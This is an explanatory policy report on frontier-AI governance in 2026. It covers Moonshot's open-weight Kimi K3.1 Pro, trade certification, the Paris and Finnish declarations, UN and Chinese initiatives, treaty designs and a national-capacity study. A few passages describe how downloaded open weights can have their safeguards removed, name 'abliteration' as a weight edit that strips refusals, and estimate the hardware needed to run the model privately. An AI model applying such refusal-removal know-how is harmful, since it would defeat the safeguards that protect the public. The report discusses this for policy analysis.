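Moonshot introduced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

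Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that before publishing the weights, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data as a precaution, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%, so the removal reduced what would have been a 57.5-percentage-point increase by about a sixth. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account unusually frank for a product launch.

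People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards more easily than they can add skills it never learned, although someone with enough hacking data and computing power could still train it to hack. Moonshot's choice was therefore a sensible kind of safeguard, even if its measured effect was modest.

A criminal group in a certified country could download the model's weights without an importer and run them on its own chips, so a regulator would have no service provider to fine. The government could forbid websites and cloud companies from hosting the model, and honest businesses would obey, but the group could still get a copy from someone who had already downloaded it.

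Hardware is still a small obstacle. At four bits per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run it at a normal speed, though, the group would need at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so the group would need three servers. Renting all 24 chips would cost $72 an hour, assuming a price of $3 an hour per chip.

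Under the data-centre licences that Trager and colleagues suggest, large operators would have to report customers who use frontier models for high-risk purposes. This might catch the group if it rented from a big cloud company, but not if it rented from an operator with fewer than 1,000 chips. The American chip rule would not help either, even if the group were Chinese, because 24 H100s are only about 3% of the threshold.

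Open weights have one advantage for foreign regulators. The London institute can examine every part of Kimi K3.1 Pro without permission from Moonshot, Beijing or Washington, whereas in September it could not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Once the weights are public, it is too late to keep the model from anyone, but the institute can still warn hospitals and software companies about what they need to defend against.

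### Objections to restricting trade

Certification could shut out poorer states that can't afford an AI regulator. FATF's list gives some reason to worry. It has included Monaco and Kuwait, but most of the countries on it are much poorer. Trager and colleagues reply that the new organisation could monitor companies for such states and help them build regulators. ICAO has done something similar. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries helped train its officials, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

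That addresses cost better than fairness. A country with no frontier developer and no large data centre poses little risk as a place to build models, yet an export ban could stop its hospitals from buying AI. Members could require certification only from states that host large-scale training, and let other states buy finished AI services without it.

Retaliation is harder to prevent. If the members banned Chinese models, China could stop selling them something they needed, and a government under that pressure might demand an exemption. Other members would then ask for one too. Putting the bans into every member's law makes quiet exemptions harder, but it also draws all the members into a dispute with one large country. The members could reduce the risk by publishing the standards long before any ban and applying them to allies as strictly as to rivals.

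The bans might also break WTO law, though it is debatable whether that law applies to AI at all. Trager and colleagues argue that the bans would probably be lawful. The main trade treaties allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism, and the treaties contain separate exceptions for national security. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, WTO panels consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

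Preventing a catastrophe is clearly an important enough goal, but a ban could be hard to defend on two of the other questions. Banning a model that anyone can download contributes little to safety. And if a careful company in an uncertified country offers to let a member's institute test its model, testing is an obvious alternative to a ban. Members would have a stronger case if they let such companies qualify individually, although this would put less pressure on the companies' government.

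The most serious objection is that the United States and China have little reason to join. Trager and colleagues argue that leading states want safe AI and access to foreign markets, and that their companies fear a public backlash like the one against nuclear power after Chernobyl. They suggest reserving board seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. They concede that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power.

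The United States and China are also hard to pressure. The other members would hurt themselves by refusing American models, and they can't cut off the United States from chips that American companies design. China is already losing access to those chips for strategic reasons, so threatening to withhold them over safety has less force. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports. If China adopted every standard and still could not buy the chips, certification would offer it little. China has also promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

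Washington could change this by attaching safety terms to its licences. For example, it could let a Chinese developer rent computing above the threshold if an outside institute tested each model before the developer published the weights. That would influence a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro while its developer could still change it. But to get safer Chinese models, American officials would have to accept stronger Chinese competitors, which they wrote the November rule to prevent.

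## What the proposed international frameworks would do

No group of governments has tried to certify countries as Trager and colleagues proposed. But in the second half of 2026, governments founded one international AI organisation and signed two declarations on frontier models, and the UN Secretary-General asked for a global framework within a year. Researchers have designed institutions that would go much further.

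These proposals can be compared by whether they set a minimum standard for frontier models, give evaluators access to those models, and require governments to share news of incidents. Other points of comparison are whether they have a way to update their rules as models improve, whether they include the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, and what happens to a government or company that breaks the rules.

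### The two declarations

The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. It had 22 signatures that day from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan. Other leaders can still sign.

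The Call asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

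It is odd for governments to ask companies for mandatory testing, because a company's promise to test its models is voluntary unless a law requires the testing. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, which already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The other 12 could pass similar laws without waiting for anyone, which would create requirements that a foreign evaluation could satisfy.

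The proposal to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold is more original, since yearly summits meet regardless of what models can do. But usually only the developer knows that a model has crossed a threshold, so the institution would depend on a legal duty to report it. The Call leaves open who would define the thresholds and what the assembled governments could decide.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris declaration. The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's version lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

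Press counts differ from the Dutch list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported six countries and ten companies on 10 November. That count left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and included Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The Dutch list is the better evidence because a government that signed the declaration published it. Five of the nine governments on that list had also signed the Call for Control, so 24 countries had signed at least one of the two texts.

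The Paris declaration makes more specific promises than the Call, but it also qualifies most of them.

| Subject | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Set up a common framework, with shared technical standards and tools | No date, and no level of risk that models must stay below |
| Evaluation results | Publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings, a term the signatories did not define |
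| Safety standards | Ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities establish or recognise | Depends on each country having such standards |
| Outside testing | Developers support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements |
| Shutdown | Developers build in ways to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within the developer's control |
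| Incidents | Commit in general to information sharing and early warning | Signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting, and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Liability | Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | No promise to legislate |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure, confidential channels | Only for concerns about systemic risks, raised on reasonable grounds |

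If the declaration had existed on 1 September, Anthropic could probably have launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British testers and still have kept its promise, by describing its American-only release as an existing arrangement. OpenAI could still have taken 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because the declaration sets no deadline and Australia did not sign it. The promise about shutting models down does not cover weights that people have already downloaded. The signatories acknowledge this danger and mention "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

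Two of the promises could still help with mutual recognition. The first, a standard format for results, would settle one of the questions the international testing network left open in February. The second, on safety standards, also covers standards that a national authority merely recognises. If Canada recognised the security rules in the EU's Code of Practice, the companies that signed in Paris would already have promised to follow those rules in Canada.

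Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. The article also notes that there are no shared risk limits. None of the signatories seems to have replied publicly. They could reply that national authorities are responsible for enforcement, and that the companies have now promised to obey those authorities' standards. That is a reasonable answer for France, where EU law applies, but a weak one for Britain, which has no such law, so CeSIA's criticism is mostly right.

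### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants a framework with wider membership. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and put independent oversight in place. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

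Guterres told the Security Council the next day that cooperation meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted AI companies to be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

The UN already has two bodies to build on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country, first met in Geneva the same month. Neither can inspect a model or order a company to do anything.

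A year is enough time for a narrow treaty, since governments adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl. A year is probably too short for a framework with its own oversight body, because governments would have to agree on who pays for the body, which models it covers and what its inspectors may see. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

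China has meanwhile started its own organisation. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Guterres attended the ceremony. The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)).

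Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to 37. By 9 November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

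The organisation's stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Most of the plans China has described concern development. Cao and Sun quote the foreign ministry as saying that the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South, and China is still setting it up. In June, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had also described it as a platform for innovation and practical cooperation. China has not announced any safety standard, testing programme or penalty for members.

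The organisation could still contribute to safety. Many of its members lack the experts and computers needed to judge a foreign evaluation, and training could help with that. It may also be the easiest place for them to discuss open-weight Chinese models, which their companies can download and run. Members can also join other agreements, as Kazakhstan did by signing both the Shanghai agreement and the Call for Control.

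### Two designs with stronger powers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. Under the treaty, developers could train models above a compute threshold only with strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

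Because the pause depends on that judgement, governments should find the treaty easier to sign than an immediate moratorium. A government that expects its companies' models to be safe would expect to lose little. The main difficulty is agreeing in advance on what counts as unacceptable, because governments have no common pass mark even for simple tests. Without one, every pause would lead to a dispute between the institute that ordered it and the country that would lose money.

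The institutes would also need new powers, since most of them now depend on developers' goodwill. The treaty's compute threshold would need frequent updates, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The treaty's flexible structure could allow this if technical experts could lower the threshold without every member ratifying the change.

The four-institution plan appears in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues. It divides the work among bodies that governments could set up separately:

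- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would give more countries access to advanced AI
- an AI Safety Project, which would bring leading researchers together to work on safety.

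Governments have since begun parts of this plan without adopting it as a whole. The UN's scientific panel does much of the Commission's work. The Shanghai organisation could take on some of the Collaborative's work, and participants in the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips for the same purpose. Mutual recognition needs the Governance Organization most, because a host could rely on its standards and perhaps on its monitoring, but governments have done less to create it than the other parts.

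Separating the institutions makes it easier to start, since a dispute over inspections would not stop scientists from writing a joint report. But it lets governments set up the parts they like and put off the rest. A single agreement that gives countries access to advanced AI in return for accepting the safety standards might work better.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Minimum standard | Access for evaluators | Incident sharing | Updating | United States and China | Consequence of breach |
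|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Asks for common standards but sets none | Asks companies to provide it | Asks for shared reporting | Suggests meetings of states at capability thresholds | Neither had signed by 21 September 2026 | None |
| Paris declaration | National standards only | "Where appropriate" | Supported in principle, with no deadline | Test methods should keep pace with models | Neither, but several American companies signed | None |
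| UN call | Still open | Asks for independent evaluation | Asks for openness about incidents and near misses | Still open | Both are UN members, but neither has committed itself | Still open |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | China only | None announced |
| Conditional treaty | Strict oversight above a compute threshold | Mandatory audits | Not a main element | A flexible structure that can follow new research | Needs both | A pause in development |
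| Four institutions | One of the four would set it | Possibly, through monitoring | Not a main element | Expert consensus could inform new standards | Needs both for its standards to work fully | Undecided |

The four political initiatives have no penalties, and the only proposal with a definite penalty is a design that no government has adopted. This is partly because governments agree on goals more easily than on punishments, though a declaration can later lead to a treaty. Without penalties, none of the four could yet replace a host regulator's own powers. If Canada stopped requiring evaluations because OpenAI had promised in Paris to support them, Canada would have no remedy if OpenAI decided that a particular evaluation was not appropriate.

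Incident sharing is the most promising subject for an early treaty. The Call, the Paris declaration and Guterres all support it, and a government can warn others without revealing how a model works. The two scholarly designs cover it less, though an incident in one member state would be a good reason to use the treaty's power to pause development in another.

### How many countries have the capacity?

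A country could sign an agreement and still lack the staff to carry it out. The best recent evidence on how many countries are ready comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference published in November 2026. In it, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) and their contributors assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Canada, Brazil and India. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer.

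The report comes mainly from Chinese institutions. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing. Two of the report's three leaders work at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the third works at the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the Conference, while the wider list of contributors includes Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution. The researchers did not rank countries, and they published their criteria, which makes the findings easier to check.

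They used public information to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and graded each country on each indicator as S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Grades S and A mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026 to count, while evidence of enforcement and other action could date from January 2024 onwards.

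The table gives the main results that bear on recognition, with the number of countries worked out from the published shares.

| Indicator | Share with grade S or A | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | About 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | More than half | At least 13 |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% | At least 10 |
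| Adversarial testing and evaluation of whole systems | Fewer than 40% | At most 9 |
| Mutual recognition, disputes and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% | At most 7 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% | At most 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter | About 6 |

Countries are much better at attending meetings and writing standards than at the practical work that recognition requires. Mutual recognition of evaluations needs a competent tester in both countries. With nine countries that have one, only 36 of the 276 pairs in the sample (13%) would qualify. If six countries have working systems for incident reports, only 15 pairs (about 5%) could rely on each other to collect those reports domestically. One-sided recognition is less demanding because only the home regulator has to run the tests, but the host still needs people who can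 tell a good test report from a bad one.

Even nine may be too many. A country can get an A for evaluation if its domestic institutions have published results from adversarial tests and from tests of whole systems or agents, and companies' own reports count as evidence. A government with no testers might therefore score well because its country has a large AI company. But the study may understate capacity elsewhere, since the researchers counted missing public evidence as a "no" and ignored general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI.

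The result for mutual recognition, indicator 5.4, needs even more care. Qiao and colleagues asked six questions under this heading:

1. Has the national accreditation body joined an international recognition arrangement?
2. Has the country signed an agreement or joint statement with another on regulatory cooperation involving AI?
3. Does it have a way to handle cross-border disputes or complaints about AI?
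4. Has it taken part in joint investigations or similar cooperation on AI?
5. Has a court or regulator issued a decision about a foreign AI provider?
6. Does it review AI services from abroad for compliance or control their access to its market?

To get an A, a country needs a yes on questions 4 and 5 and on either 3 or 6. It does not need a yes on questions 1 or 2, which are the closest to recognition. It could therefore get an A without joining any arrangement if it accepted cross-border complaints about AI, investigated a foreign chatbot with its neighbours and ruled against the provider. A country that had only joined a recognition arrangement and signed cooperation agreements would get a D.

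The study mainly shows that few countries regularly enforce rules against foreign AI providers. This matters for mutual recognition because a country that can't act against a foreign developer has few options left after it withdraws recognition. The study does not show that up to seven countries recognise one another's AI certificates, and the arrangements in its first question cover accreditation in general, not tests of frontier models.

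The report recommends that governments first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Microsoft asked for something similar in December, so the idea has supporters in both countries.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements that it controls. In September 2026 President Trump convened leading executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A year earlier Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control over AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration.

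China's government speaks much more favourably of global institutions. People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called AI a "litmus test" for global governance. Qiao and colleagues recount that the chair's statement from a July conference in Shanghai called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis management, which went further than the new organisation's published aims. But China has not signed the Call or the Paris declaration, and it is not a member of the international testing network.

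Each position also suits the country that holds it. American companies have the strongest public models, so a global body with power over frontier development would constrain them most. China has less access to advanced chips and would gain from rules that treat access to technology as a matter of fairness. When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan for the Shanghai organisation in July 2025, he warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. An earlier World Internet Conference report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), argues for a UN-centred system and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation.

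Both sides are acting out of self-interest, but their concerns are reasonable. The United States worries that international inspectors could leak its companies' methods, and that a body with nearly 200 members would act too slowly. China distrusts standards written mainly by American allies, especially if they were later used to decide who could buy chips. The two countries' domestic records also make the contrast in their diplomacy less clear. China requires some AI services to submit security assessments to a regulator but is vague about what its new organisation would require of members. The United States has no binding federal law, but it has tested models jointly with Britain and belongs to the testing network.

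The two governments might still reach a narrow agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the nuclear notification convention in 1986, while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. An AI version could require a state to warn another when an agent from its territory had entered the other's important systems. It would not need inspections or agreement on how to regulate companies. But, as under the original, the state responsible would decide what to report, and neither government would be keen to admit to an intrusion that looked like espionage.

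### What could start without them

Even without either power, the 24 countries that signed the Call or the Paris declaration could do much of what those texts describe. They could require developers to test models before selling them in these countries, adopt a single form for incident reports and publish evaluation results in a shared format. They could also test open-weight Chinese models together. To test closed American models, they would depend on the companies' cooperation and the US government's tolerance, as Britain did in September.

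The Shanghai organisation can operate without the United States, but it could hardly continue without China, its founder and host. Three of the four institutions in the 2023 plan could also begin without both powers. A scientific commission needs experts more than particular governments, a research project could use open-weight models, and a group of countries could share computing power. The fourth, a standard-setting body, could also write standards without them, but it could apply those standards to American and Chinese developers only through its members' markets.

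A UN framework could exist without American or Chinese support, but it would be weak. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but the resolution can't impose binding rules on AI companies. The Security Council can bind governments, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

The conditional treaty is the only proposal that makes little sense unless both countries join. Its main power is to pause the training of dangerous models. If only one country joined, a pause would stop that country's companies while their main competitors caught up. If neither joined, the institutes would have few frontier training runs to pause.
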